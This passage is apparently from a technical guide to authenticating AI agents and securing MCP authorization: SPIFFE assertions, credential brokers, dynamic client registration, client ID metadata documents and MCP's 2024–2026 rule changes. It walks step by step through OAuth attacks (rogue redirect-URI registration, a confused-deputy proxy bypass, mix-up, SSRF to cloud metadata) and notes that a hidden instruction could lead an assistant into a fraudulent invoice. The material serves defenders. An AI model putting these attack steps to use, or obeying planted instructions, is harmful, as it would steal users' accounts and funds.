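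When a gateway sits between the assistant and the CRM server, the assistant can connect to the gateway with mutual TLS and identify itself to the server with a signed request. Salowey wants the logs to record both identities when both are available. An investigator could then see which program sent a bad request and which gateway carried it.

### Replacing the client secret

The assistant also has to authenticate to the authorization server when it exchanges Ana's approval code for an access token. If it uses a key pair instead of a shared secret, it authenticates by signing a short statement called an assertion. The operator still has to give the assistant a private key and keep the server's copy of the public key up to date.

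Schwenkschuster, Kasselmann and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication*, let the assistant use the credential it already has. With SPIFFE's JWT format, the request looks like this (line breaks added and encoding removed):

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.employer.example

grant_type=authorization_code
&code=...
&code_verifier=...
&client_assertion_type=
  urn:ietf:params:oauth:client-assertion-type:jwt-spiffe
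&client_assertion=<token signed by the identity server>
```

Here the identity server signs the assertion, so the authorization server needs only the trust domain's public keys and a record that links the SPIFFE identifier to a client. The employer can replace the assistant's keys every hour without changing that record.

The authorization server checks the signature and expiry, matches the identifier to the client, and confirms that it is the token's only audience. The audience check matters because this JWT is a bearer credential. If the audience also included a second server, that server could reuse the token to impersonate the assistant. The sample token in the draft lasts five minutes, which limits the damage from a leak. A client can avoid bearer credentials by authenticating with its certificate over mutual TLS, or by sending a Workload Identity Token with a freshly signed proof.

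The authorization server must already be configured to trust the client's SPIFFE domain. That is easy to arrange for the employer's own login server but harder for the billing company's. If the billing company doesn't use SPIFFE, an ordinary signed assertion is probably simpler, because the company then needs only the assistant's public key.

### What a leak exposes

If an attacker finds one of the assistant's credentials in a log file, how long they can use it depends on the credential's lifetime and on whether the private key leaked too.

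| What the attacker has | What it allows | Longest use if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| A 90-day API key | Everything the key permits, from any machine | 90 days |
| A one-hour bearer token | Everything the token permits, from any machine | 1 hour |
| A one-hour key-bound token without its key | At most, replaying a proof that leaked with it | Usually seconds or minutes |
| A one-hour key-bound token and its key | Everything the token permits, from any machine | 1 hour |
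| Control of the running assistant | Use of its key and of each renewed credential | Until the operator removes the intruder |

If an attacker steals a credential at a random point in its lifetime, the API key has an average of 45 days left and the one-hour token has 30 minutes. Even in 30 minutes, an attacker making ten requests per second could read 18,000 customer records, so short-lived tokens also need narrow permissions and rate limits.

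If the employer notices the theft quickly, it can stop a stolen API key from working sooner than a short-lived token would expire. After five minutes, for example, it can delete the key, and the service will reject the next request, while a self-contained one-hour token may keep working for up to 55 more minutes. Campbell and colleagues don't require services to check a list of withdrawn identity tokens, and shutting down the assistant doesn't cancel the tokens it already holds. The short-lived token is still usually safer, because it expires even if nobody notices the leak.

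With very short lifetimes, however, even a brief outage of the identity server can outlast a credential and leave the assistant unable to prove its identity.

### Agents outside the trust domain

When the assistant contacts the billing company, an instance name in its identifier could reveal how many copies are running or where they run, which the employer may not want to share. Salowey suggests that a gateway at the edge of the employer's network replace the instance's identity with that of the service as a whole. The billing company's logs then identify the sales assistant but not the copy, so tracing a bad invoice to one copy also requires the employer's logs.

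A coding tool on a contractor's laptop is harder to identify. The contractor could modify the tool and still run it under the same name, and evidence from the operating system is weak if the employer doesn't control it. If the employer manages the laptop, a security chip can hold a key that malware can't copy and can help show that the machine is in an approved state. Otherwise, the realistic option is to treat the tool as a public client, have the contractor log in, and bind the resulting token to a key on the laptop. The service can then verify who logged in and that the same key is still in use, but not exactly what software holds the key.

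*WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a draft that expired in September 2026, proposes a credential that names both an agent and its owner. In one version, a developer uses a hardware security key to sign the agent's request for a credential. A campus network could then place the agent in its owner's part of the network instead of treating it as a guest. Ni and Liu warn that a compromised agent could trick its owner into signing a malicious request. The design fits a personal tool better than Ana's assistant, which serves a whole sales team and would need a separate credential for each user. An OAuth access token already names both the user and the assistant without changing the assistant's identity.

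A bot that visits a public website usually has no account there. Traditionally, the site identifies it by a line of text in the request, which any program can copy, or by checking whether the request comes from a known network address. Web Bot Auth, another IETF effort, replaces these methods with HTTP Message Signatures. The bot's operator publishes its public keys in a directory on its own domain. The bot signs each request and includes the directory's address, and the website fetches the key and checks the signature.

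If the sales assistant looked up a customer's opening hours this way, the website could verify that the request came from a bot that `employer.example` operates. It could then allow, rate-limit or block the bot without affecting other visitors. The signature would not show that Ana had asked for the lookup or that the bot was harmless. Anyone can register a domain and publish a key, so the website still has to decide which operators to trust.

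### Keeping credentials away from the model

The rule that credentials must never enter the model's context applies to all of these. Telling the model to keep a token secret is weak protection, because that instruction is just more text in the context.

A credential broker keeps the token out of the model's context. The model outputs only the name of a tool and its arguments, such as `create_invoice` with a customer number and an amount. The broker, which is ordinary software, checks that the assistant may use that tool, obtains a suitable token, adds it to the request, and sends the request to the billing service. It removes any credentials from the response before returning it to the model.

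The broker can be part of the assistant's own program if the model can only choose from fixed tools. An agent that writes and runs code needs stronger separation. Salowey lists files, environment variables and local connections as common ways to deliver credentials to a workload. A model with command-line access could read the files and variables with a single command, and code it wrote could request a credential over the local connection. The broker should therefore run outside the environment where the agent's code runs, and the SPIFFE helper should not give that code the broker's identity.

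The broker must also decide where it may send each token. If it sent the billing token to any address the model chose, an attacker could steal the token by getting the model to choose the attacker's address. A well-built broker prevents theft but not misuse, since it may still attach a valid token when the model requests a fraudulent invoice.

### The same software under a different prompt

Attestation shows which program is running, but not what text its model will read. The employer could narrow this gap by having the identity server check a hash of the system prompt and the tool list, and withhold a credential if either had changed without approval. Ni and Liu point to a proposed evidence format that would also describe an agent's integrity and how its model was trained. But these checks happen when the server issues or renews a credential, and the assistant reads new text throughout the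 day.

The assistant could create a correct invoice on Monday and, after reading a hidden instruction, a fraudulent one on Tuesday. Its container image, system prompt and identifier would be the same on both days, so its identity would not distinguish the two invoices.

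## Letting unknown clients register themselves

The billing company has never dealt with Ana's employer, so it has no reason to trust the employer's identity server, and its own authorization server has no record of the sales assistant. Dynamic client registration (DCR) lets the assistant create that record itself. The assistant sends the authorization server a description of itself and gets a client identifier in return. *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Protocol* (Richer, Jones and colleagues, 2015), better known as RFC 7591, defines this exchange.

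### The request and the response

The assistant finds the registration address in the authorization server's published metadata and sends a request like this:

```
POST /register HTTP/1.1
Host: login.billing.example
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "client_name": "Sales Assistant",
  "logo_uri": "https://assistant.employer.example/logo.png",
  "client_uri": "https://assistant.employer.example/",
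  "policy_uri": "https://assistant.employer.example/privacy",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.employer.example/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code", "refresh_token"],
  "response_types": ["code"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "client_secret_basic",
  "scope": "invoices.create",
  "contacts": ["agents@employer.example"],
  "software_id": "b1f7-sales-assistant",
  "software_version": "4.2"
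}
```

The server stores a record and replies:

```
HTTP/1.1 201 Created
Content-Type: application/json
Cache-Control: no-store

{
  "client_id": "c-81f3a",
  "client_secret": "q7Zt...",
  "client_id_issued_at": 1796464800,
  "client_secret_expires_at": 1804240800,
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code"],
  ... (the other fields, as registered)
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `client_name`, `logo_uri` | The name and picture for the approval page |
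| `client_uri`, `policy_uri` | Pages about the client and its privacy policy, which the server should show as links |
| `redirect_uris` | The addresses that may receive authorization codes |
| `grant_types`, `response_types` | The OAuth flows the client wants to use |
| `token_endpoint_auth_method` | How the client will authenticate; a public client sends `none` |
| `scope` | The permissions the client may later request |
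| `contacts` | How to reach the people responsible for the client |
| `software_id`, `software_version` | The developer's own labels; `software_id` should be the same for every copy and version |
| `client_id` | The identifier the server has assigned |
| `client_secret` | The client's password at this server, if it is a confidential client |
| `client_id_issued_at`, `client_secret_expires_at` | When the server issued the identifier, and when the secret expires (0 means never) |

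A client that signs its requests instead of using a secret can also send `jwks_uri`, the address of its public keys.

The server returns the whole record because it may change what the client asked for. Here the billing company has removed `refresh_token`, so the assistant must send Ana back for approval when its access token expires. If the server refuses the request, it returns an error code such as `invalid_redirect_uri`. The new identifier works only at the server that issued it. Under the July 2026 rules of the Model Context Protocol, a client must register again if a service moves to another authorization server.

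### Who may register

Open registration lets anyone who can reach the registration address create a client. Richer and colleagues recommend that servers allow this so that software from different makers can connect easily.

A server can instead require an initial access token, a credential that authorizes its holder to register clients. A developer typically gets one by signing up at the authorization server's website. The token contains no information about the software, but if every copy of a program registers with the same token, the server can trace all those records to one developer. However, the developer has to contact the server's operator beforehand, which DCR was meant to avoid.

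A software statement is a JWT in which the developer or a third party signs some of the values in the request. If the server trusts the signer, the signed values override unsigned ones. The statement usually ships with every copy of the program, so an attacker can copy it. The harm depends on which values it covers. In the standard's sample request, the signed part contains the software ID, name and home page, while the redirect URIs are unsigned. An attacker could combine the signed name with their own redirect URI. If the statement also included the redirect URIs, the server would send any authorization codes to the real client's address.

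### Why MCP adopted open registration

RFC 7591 was written for services that many organizations run using the same published design. IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* gives the example of email, where one client may connect to many providers and its developer can't arrange access with each of them.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had the same problem, and its March 2025 revision recommended DCR for both clients and servers, partly to spare users from registering clients by hand. The revision also set a default address, `/register`, for servers that publish no metadata. It left registration policy to each server, apart from requiring redirect URIs to use HTTPS or point to the user's own machine. An attacker's website with a certificate meets that requirement. MCP has since deprecated DCR in favor of metadata documents that clients publish themselves, but keeps it for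 compatibility.

### Unverified names and logos

An authorization server has to treat everything in an open registration as the client's own unverified claim. A malicious program can register as "Sales Assistant", link to the real product's logo and copy its `software_id`. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol give the example of a program that registers as Claude Desktop and gets access from users who recognize the name. In *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD*, Parecki (2026) argues that DCR leaves every trust decision to the authorization server and gives it nothing to base those decisions on.

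Richer and colleagues suggest that the server warn users when the logo and the redirect URI are on different domains, or reject a known `software_id` that arrives with a new redirect URI. An attacker can pass the domain check by hosting a copy of the logo on his own site. The `software_id` check is harder to get around, but if the attacker registers before the real client, the server will treat the real client as the impostor.

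### An attacker's own redirect URI

Exact matching of redirect URIs stops an attacker from using the assistant's `client_id` with his own address. Open registration lets him get around this check by registering his own client with that address. The attack would work like this at the billing company.

1. The attacker registers a client named "Sales Assistant" with the redirect URI `https://sales-assistant-login.example/cb`. The server gives it the identifier `c-99e02`.
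2. He generates a code verifier, computes the code challenge, and builds a link to the billing company's real login server. The link contains `c-99e02`, his redirect URI, his challenge and the scope `invoices.create`.
3. He emails Ana the link and tells her that her assistant has lost its connection to the billing service.
4. Ana opens the link. The domain and certificate are genuine, and her usual login works. The page asks whether Sales Assistant may create invoices, and she agrees.
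5. The server compares the redirect URI in the link with the registered one. They match, so it sends the code to the attacker's site.
6. The attacker submits the code with his verifier and receives an access token.

He can now create invoices in Ana's name with his own bank details on them.

PKCE does not prevent this attack, because the matching verifier at step 6 shows only that whoever redeems the code also started the request, and here the attacker did both. *Weaponize the MCP*, a security researcher's essay, makes this point and adds that passkeys don't help either, because the victim logs in at the real site. The `state` and `iss` checks don't help because the attacker's own client performs them. DPoP would only bind the token to the attacker's key.

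*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same attack on a service that gives coding tools access to an application's error reports. The researchers tested 119 servers and found that 114 accepted any redirect URI from an anonymous client. This flaw accounts for seven of the nine entries their work added to CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

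### Floods and stale records

An open registration endpoint lets anyone add records to the authorization server's database. An attacker who sent 100 requests a second would create 8.64 million records a day. Ordinary use also adds a record for each installed copy of a program.

A server can avoid storing registration records by encoding each one, usually encrypted, in the `client_id`. A flood of registrations then can't fill a database. But an administrator also has no records to list or delete, and has to keep a separate list of identifiers to reject.

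Operators of servers that do store records will eventually want to delete old ones. RFC 7591 gives a client no way to detect the deletion. Ana would see the same error page as if the assistant had never registered, and the assistant might keep using the invalid identifier.

A companion specification, *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Management Protocol* (RFC 7592; Richer, Jones and colleagues, 2015), partly solves this problem by adding a web address for the client's record and a registration access token to the registration response. The client can use them to read, replace or delete its record. If the record no longer exists, the server returns a 401 error, so the assistant could check that its record still exists before sending Ana to log in. When a client deletes its record, the server should also cancel that client's access and refresh tokens where possible.

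The specification has only experimental status, and servers that offer DCR don't have to support it. It also gives every client another long-lived bearer credential to protect. Someone who stole the assistant's registration access token could add their own redirect URI to a client that Ana already trusts.

### Addresses that the server fetches

Several registration fields contain web addresses, from which the authorization server may fetch the client's logo, policy page or public keys. Richer and colleagues suggest checking that the displayed pages exist and scanning them for malware. Fetching these addresses lets an attacker make the server send requests to destinations the attacker chooses, which is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). For example, an attacker could set `logo_uri` to `http://169.254.169.254/`, which on the major cloud platforms leads to an internal service that can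 return the machine's credentials. The attacker can't reach that service from outside, but the authorization server may be able to.

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends blocking private and reserved network addresses, applying the same rule to every redirect, and routing these requests through a proxy that enforces it. Checking a domain name once is not enough, because its owner can point it to an internal address between the check and the fetch. Malware scans have a similar weakness, since a page can change after the scan. The billing company could instead show no logos or links for self-registered clients, which would remove most of the fetches and make impostors less convincing.

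### Blocking one product

Suppose the billing company learns that a note-taking app leaks tokens and wants to block it. Two thousand customers use the app, and each installation has its own `client_id`. Searching for the app's name would also find unrelated programs with the same name and miss copies registered under a different one. The `software_id` is optional and unverified. Redirect URIs don't help much with desktop programs because many use the same `localhost` addresses. Even if an administrator finds and disables all 2,000 records, the installations can register again.

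South points out that open registration also leaves no record linking a client to an accountable developer. The `contacts` field is no more reliable than the name, so the billing company may have nobody to contact. Initial access tokens would help, because the company could cancel the developer's token and disable every client registered with it.

### The confused deputy attack on a proxy

Few existing authorization servers offer DCR. In tests described in Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth*, 27 of 660 supported it. A company that wants to offer an MCP server therefore often puts a proxy in front of its existing authorization server. The proxy registers MCP clients and acts as their authorization server, but it connects to the company's existing server as one ordinary client. It uses the same fixed identifier, such as `mcp-proxy`, whichever program is making the request.

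Suppose the billing company has set up its service this way. When Ana first connects the assistant, the original login server prompts her to let `mcp-proxy` access her invoices, and she agrees. That server sends a code to the proxy, which exchanges it for a token and issues its own code to the assistant.

The guidance from the Model Context Protocol lists four conditions that together make an attack possible:

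- The proxy uses one fixed client identifier at the original login server.
- The proxy lets MCP clients register dynamically.
- The original login server stores a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval and skips the question next time.
- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each MCP client before forwarding the request.

The attack then takes one click from Ana.

1. The attacker registers a client at the proxy with his own redirect URI and gets the identifier `c-99e02`.
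2. He sends Ana a link to the proxy's authorization address that contains this identifier.
3. Ana clicks, and the proxy forwards her browser to the original login server as `mcp-proxy`.
4. The login server finds the cookie from her earlier approval and returns a code to the proxy without showing her a page.
5. The proxy issues its own code for `c-99e02` and sends it to the attacker's redirect URI.
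6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and reads Ana's invoices through the proxy.

The proxy is the confused deputy, because it uses its legitimate access to Ana's invoices on the attacker's behalf. The original login server can't prevent this because Ana did approve `mcp-proxy`, and the server can't identify which program is using the proxy.

The proxy can identify the client making each request, so it can record approvals for each pair of user and client. It would have a record for Ana and `c-81f3a`, her real assistant, but none for Ana and `c-99e02`, so it would stop before step 3 and ask her to approve a client she had never tried to connect.

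Obsidian Security found a way around this defense. The attacker approves his own client in his own browser, copies the URL the proxy redirects him to, and sends it to Ana. The link takes her directly to the original login server, skipping the proxy's approval page. To stop this, the proxy has to tie the `state` value to a cookie in the browser where the client was approved. Ana's browser doesn't have that cookie, so the proxy rejects the login server's response. The proxy must set the cookie only after approval, and should give it a name starting with `__Host-` so that an attacker who controls a subdomain can't plant his own cookie in Ana's browser.

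The MCP server of Square, a payments company, asked for approval but had this flaw. With one click from a user who had connected before, the researchers could obtain a token that gave access to transaction history and bank account details. Square responded by restricting redirect URIs at registration, but attackers could still use clients registered before the fix. In December 2026 the security group Salt Labs described similar weaknesses at three more services, including another payments company, according to EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers Could Have Enabled Account Takeovers* (2026).

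### How much the user's approval protects

The main argument for open registration is that a `client_id` grants no access until a user approves the client, so the attacker's new record doesn't by itself let him see Ana's invoices. He might also have registered by hand under a false name, and phishing through OAuth approval pages doesn't depend on DCR.

The argument does not cover the client credentials grant, which involves no user. RFC 7591 lets clients register for this grant too, so if the billing company allowed it for self-registered clients, a stranger could get a token without anyone's approval. An operator should refuse this grant under open registration.

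For the authorization code flow, the argument depends on what the approval page shows. Ana might see one of these:

| On the page | Her assistant | The attacker's client |
|---|---|---|
| Address bar | `login.billing.example` | `login.billing.example` |
| Name | Sales Assistant | Sales Assistant |
| Logo | The employer's logo | A copy of it |
| Permission | Create invoices | Create invoices |
| Destination, if shown | `assistant.employer.example` | `sales-assistant-login.example` |

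Only the destination differs, and Zhou and colleagues found that 72 of the 119 servers they studied did not display it. Without it, Ana can't tell which client she is approving. If the page shows the destination, she can catch the attack by reading it, as long as she knows where her assistant runs. She can't do this in the proxy attack because she sees no page.

Manual registration is also a stronger barrier than the argument implies. *Weaponize the MCP* notes that Google asks for a company name, a domain and contact details before a client can request access to Google users' accounts. A determined attacker can invent some of these details, but each attempt takes longer and leaves more evidence for investigators.

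### Controls for operators who must keep DCR

Some operators have to keep DCR because their users' clients support nothing newer. An allowlist of redirect URIs is the most effective control against the redirect attack because it prevents the server from sending a code to the attacker's website. Obsidian Security saw live servers that accepted only `localhost`, app-specific addresses such as `cursor://`, and approved domains. The server should compare the complete hostname, since searching for "localhost" would also accept `localhost.attacker.example`. It should also apply the allowlist to existing records, which Square's fix did not do.

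An allowlist is inconvenient for hosted clients. Ana's assistant receives codes at her employer's domain, so someone at the billing company would have to approve that domain before she could connect. Blanco (2026), in *La vulnerabilidad OAuth en MCP que roba cuentas con un click*, describes a middle ground used by a service called Stream Vessel. Anyone can register a client there, but each user approves up to ten redirect URIs for their own account, and the server checks that list after the user logs in.

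Rate limits slow floods of registrations, but an attacker with many network addresses can get around them, and an office that shares one address may hit them by accident. Expiry limits how many records a flood can leave on the server. If the server deleted every registration that no user had approved within an hour, the records from a flood of 100 requests a second would level off at about 360,000. Clients that users have approved should last much longer, or people like Ana will keep finding that their identifiers have expired.

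The server can also restrict what self-registered clients may request. *Weaponize the MCP* recommends a fixed list of scopes that leaves out sensitive actions such as transferring funds. The billing company could let these clients draft invoices but require Ana to send them herself.

An allowlist that accepts `localhost` can't distinguish a real desktop program from a malicious one on the same computer. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol propose short-lived software statements for this case. The program's maker logs the user in through its own service, which then signs a statement. The program presents the statement to the authorization server, which checks the signature against the maker's published keys. An impostor would have to break into the maker's service or get through its login process. The operator still has to decide which makers to trust, so the method is most practical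 for a small number of widely used programs.

Finally, the approval page should show the hostname of the redirect URI in plain text and state that the client chose its own name. The attacker can pick a plausible hostname, but he can't use the employer's real one and still receive the code. With a `localhost` redirect, the hostname is the same for every program, so the page should warn Ana that a program on her own computer will get access and that the billing company can't verify which one.

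## Identifying clients by a web address instead of open registration

Under DCR, the billing company receives a description of the assistant from a stranger and has nothing to check it against. With a client ID metadata document (CIMD), the assistant's operator publishes the description at a web address, and that address serves as the client identifier. Parecki and Smith (2026), in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, specify the format, which reuses the fields of a DCR request. The assistant's file might look like this:

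```
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.employer.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Sales Assistant",
  "logo_uri": "https://assistant.employer.example/logo.png",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.employer.example/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code", "refresh_token"],
  "response_types": ["code"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_methods_supported": ["private_key_jwt"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://assistant.employer.example/keys.json"
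}
```

The employer publishes this file once, and any authorization server that supports the method can read it.

### Fetching and checking the file

The assistant first checks the billing company's server metadata for `client_id_metadata_document_supported: true`, because a server without this feature would show Ana an error page. The exchange then runs as follows.

1. The assistant sends Ana's browser to the billing company's authorization server, with the file's address as the `client_id`.
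2. The server logs Ana in and fetches the file. It accepts only a 200 ("OK") response, and should stop reading after about 5 kilobytes.
3. The server checks that the `client_id` inside the file is identical to the address it fetched.
4. It checks the redirect URI in Ana's request against those in the file, under OAuth's usual exact-match rule.
5. It shows Ana the approval page, which should include the hostname from the `client_id`.
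6. Ana agrees, and the authorization code flow continues as usual.

The server compares addresses character by character, so it would treat the assistant as a different client if `:443` were added to the hostname, even though both addresses lead to the same file.

The server must not follow HTTP redirects during the fetch. Many websites have a page that forwards visitors to any address given in the link. If the employer's site had one, an attacker could use that page's address as his `client_id` and have it forward the server to his own file. For a similar reason, Parecki and Smith forbid building the file from untrusted input. If a page on the employer's site copied redirect URIs from its own web address into a JSON response, anyone could create a client under the employer's name.

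### Caching

The server may keep a copy of the file, so that 500 users connecting in one day don't cause 500 fetches. It should follow the caching instructions that come with the file but also set its own maximum. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) recommends at most 24 hours. If the employer removes a compromised redirect URI from the file, a server that copied the file just before the change could keep accepting that URI for a day.

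If a request for the file times out, the server should keep using its last valid copy so that a brief outage of the employer's website doesn't cut off existing users. If the fetched file has the wrong `client_id`, the server should cancel the client's refresh tokens immediately.

### Authenticating with a published key

The file is public, so it can't contain a client secret. It can link to a public key, as `jwks_uri` does here, while the assistant keeps the private key. The assertion that the assistant signs when it exchanges Ana's code for a token might contain:

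```
{
  "iss": "https://assistant.employer.example/oauth/client.json",
  "sub": "https://assistant.employer.example/oauth/client.json",
  "aud": "https://login.billing.example",
  "exp": 1796464860,
  "jti": "a-51c2"
}
```

The billing company's server verifies the signature with the published key. The assistant is now a confidential client at a company that had no prior knowledge of it, without the two exchanging a secret. If a client's file lists no authentication method, the server must treat that client as public.

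### What control of a domain proves

The billing company now knows that whoever controls `assistant.employer.example` published this description, but not whether that party is honest or competent. The attacker from the DCR example can still publish a file on `sales-assistant-login.example`, call his client "Sales Assistant" and send Ana a link. If the server accepts any domain and the approval page shows only the name, the attack works as before.

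A web address gives the server something to base a policy on. The server can accept only certain domains, or treat unfamiliar ones more cautiously. In their IETF meeting slides, *Client ID Metadata Document*, Parecki and Smith (2025) suggest showing only the domain and a large warning at first. The server could drop the warning after about 10 users have approved the client, show its name after 100 and its logo after 1,000. If accounts are free, an attacker could open enough of them to reach the lower thresholds, so the server should count only established users.

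| Problem with open DCR | Effect of metadata documents |
|---|---|
| Unverified names and logos | The name and logo are still unverified, but the attacker can't use the employer's domain |
| An attacker's own redirect URI | He can't add it to the employer's file, but he can publish a file of his own |
| Floods of registrations | The server needs no permanent record for each client, though it still has to limit fetches |
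| Stale identifiers | The address works for as long as the employer publishes the file |
| Blocking one product | All 2,000 installations can share one address, so one rule blocks them |
| Requests to addresses an attacker chooses | The exposure grows, because the server now fetches a file just to identify a client |
| The confused deputy attack on a proxy | The proxy still has to ask for approval of each client |

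Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires a proxy to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client. A proxy that applied this rule only to those clients would remain open to an attacker who used a metadata document instead.

### Remaining risks and their mitigations

The most serious weakness is that a malicious program on the user's computer can impersonate a legitimate client. Suppose Ana uses a desktop tool whose file lists `http://localhost:3000/callback`. A malicious program on her laptop can send the tool's real `client_id` and listen for the authorization code at that address. The server fetches the genuine file and shows Ana the tool's name, but the malicious program receives the code. PKCE doesn't help because the malicious program also created the code challenge.

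Carleton and Parecki acknowledge that DCR has the same weakness. The mitigation for both is a warning on the approval page, which can't show which program is listening. In July 2026, Parecki still listed desktop applications as unsolved.

Server-side request forgery during the fetch has better defenses. The server must block private and reserved network addresses, as under DCR, both when fetching the file and when fetching the key and logo addresses inside it. Fetching only after the user has logged in stops anonymous visitors from triggering requests.

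An attacker might also use many authorization servers to flood somebody else's website with requests. Carleton and Parecki consider this unattractive because each fetch uses about as much bandwidth as the request that triggers it, and servers can cache the results. However, servers must not cache error responses, so caching wouldn't protect a website that answered every request with an error. Limiting the servers' outgoing requests would protect it.

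Lookalike domains such as `assistant.empl0yer.example` can fool inattentive users. A server can check the domain's age and whether it resembles a well-known one. A server that displays logos must download and serve the images itself so that an attacker can't change the picture after a review. An allowlist is more reliable than any of these measures, but it excludes legitimate new clients.

A hijacked domain could do more damage than a stolen DCR record, which works at only one authorization server. If the employer let its domain expire, the next owner could publish new redirect URIs and keys under the old `client_id`, and every server would treat the new owner's client as the same assistant. A server that had stored Ana's earlier approval might not ask her again. Parecki and Smith advise operators to keep control of the address indefinitely. Servers can ask for new consent when the domain's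 ownership record or the client's redirect URIs or keys change, although honest operators also replace keys regularly.

Some clients, such as a program under development on a laptop, have no public address. An authorization server can offer a hosting service that gives the developer a temporary address, and mark such clients as untrusted on the approval page. An internal agent often doesn't need this service. Its description file must be public, but its redirect URI can point to the company's private network because the user's browser, not the authorization server, visits that address. This doesn't work if the server requires the description file and the redirect URI to be on the same host.

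### MCP's authorization rules from 2024 to 2026

The Model Context Protocol went from no authorization rules to deprecating its first registration method in less than two years.

| Revision | Main rules | Status of DCR |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; clients and servers could agree on their own methods | Not mentioned |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE | Recommended |
| June 2025 | MCP servers name their authorization servers; clients name the service each token is for | Recommended |
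| November 2025 | Metadata documents recommended; clients must confirm that a server supports PKCE | Optional |
| July 2026 | Clients check the issuer of each response and tie stored credentials to it | Deprecated |

The March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) had clients derive the authorization server's address from the MCP server's address. This suited a small service that handled its own logins, but not a company whose login server was on another domain. The June version separated the roles of MCP server and authorization server. It required MCP servers to publish the location of their authorization servers and to reject tokens issued for other services.

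Carleton and Parecki proposed metadata documents in July 2025 to avoid the drawbacks of DCR and manual registration. They rejected signed software statements because they are more complex, and mutual TLS because an open ecosystem has no certificate authority that everyone trusts. They conceded that adding another method could make authorization harder to implement correctly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that rapid changes to the protocol may help explain the uneven security they found in deployed servers.

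The July 2026 revision deprecated DCR but did not remove it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a deprecated feature stays in the specification for at least twelve months, so DCR will remain until July 2027 or later. New implementations should not adopt it.

### The mix-up attack

An agent that connects to many services also deals with many authorization servers, and one of them may be malicious. Lauber's *Mix Up Attacks in MCP* describes how such a server can steal access to an honest one, an attack known in OAuth since 2016. Suppose an attacker runs an exchange-rate tool and its authorization server, and advertises the tool as an extension for the billing service. Ana adds the tool, and the assistant is a public client with one redirect URI for all services.

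1. The assistant notes that it is connecting to the attacker's authorization server, and sends Ana's browser there with a code challenge.
2. The attacker's server immediately redirects her browser to the billing company's real authorization server. It passes along the assistant's `client_id`, redirect URI, `state` and code challenge.
3. Ana sees the genuine login page and her assistant's genuine name, and approves.
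4. The billing company's server sends a code to the assistant's real redirect URI.
5. The assistant believes that the code came from the attacker's server, so it sends the code and the code verifier there.
6. The attacker redeems both at the billing company's server and receives an access token for Ana's invoices.

The redirect URI, `state` and PKCE checks all succeed. In Lauber's example, the attacker passes the stolen token on to the client, so the client's next request works and nobody notices.

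One defense is to use a separate redirect URI for each authorization server. The assistant would then expect the code at the address reserved for the attacker, receive it at the one reserved for the billing company, and stop. Lauber points out that this doesn't fit metadata documents well, because a client would need to customize a file that is supposed to work for every server.

Checking the issuer works with a single redirect URI. Before redirecting Ana, the assistant records the issuer identifier from the authorization server's validated metadata, here `https://login.rates.example`. The billing company's response contains `iss=https://login.billing.example`. The two differ, so the assistant never sends the code. Model Context Protocol specifies four cases:

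| Server's metadata lists support for `iss` | Response contains `iss` | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Proceeds |

In a mix-up attack, the client reads the attacker's metadata, and the attacker can leave out support for `iss`. The client must therefore check any `iss` it receives, even if the metadata doesn't list support for it. This protects users only if the honest server, here the billing company's, sends `iss`. Otherwise the client proceeds and the attack succeeds. MCP currently recommends `iss`, with a requirement expected later, while Parecki and Smith already require it from servers that accept metadata documents. Duende Software (2026) notes that its authorization server, IdentityServer, sends `iss` by default.

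The July 2026 rules also require clients to store each client secret under the issuer that created it. If the assistant stored its secret under an MCP server's address instead, an attacker who took over that server could change the authorization server it listed, and the assistant would send the old secret to the attacker. Under the rules, the assistant would find no credentials for the new issuer and would have to register again. A client with a metadata document can keep its identifier when a service changes authorization servers, because no server issued that identifier.

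Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes these changes as established OAuth practice. They matter more for agents because a conventional client often has only one authorization server, so it can't confuse that server with another.

### OpenID Federation and client attestation

A domain name doesn't show that its owner belongs to a particular industry or has passed an audit. OpenID Federation, which reached version 1.1 in May 2026, adds an authority that vouches for its members. For example, an accounting association might sign a statement containing the employer's identifier and public keys. The billing company trusts the association's key, so it can verify the employer's membership without prior contact. Larger federations can have several levels, where each authority signs for the one below. If the association expels the employer, it stops issuing the statement. However,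 somebody has to run the association's service and vet members, and both companies have to join.

Client attestation addresses impersonation by checking the running program. The developer of a mobile app runs a backend server that holds a private key, and publishes the matching public key through the app's metadata document. The app asks Apple's or Google's operating system for evidence that it is genuine, then sends that evidence to the backend. The backend checks it and signs a short-lived statement, which the app uses to authenticate to the authorization server.

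Parecki and Smith expect attestation to make impersonating a mobile app unreasonably expensive. In November 2025, they knew of no equivalent standard for desktop programs. As a partial substitute, a desktop tool's maker can sign a statement after the user logs in, but Carleton and Parecki warn that an attacker could relay requests to the maker's backend. Attestation complements the other methods, because the authorization server still needs an identifier and a reason to trust the developer.

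### Current support

The IETF's OAuth working group adopted the metadata document draft in October 2025. The third revision since then appeared on 2 November 2026, and the draft is not yet a finished standard. MCP's July 2026 rules still refer to the October 2025 version. The sample file in those rules uses a field for a single authentication method, which the draft now discourages in favor of a list. Servers may still read the older field, so this difference shouldn't break many connections.

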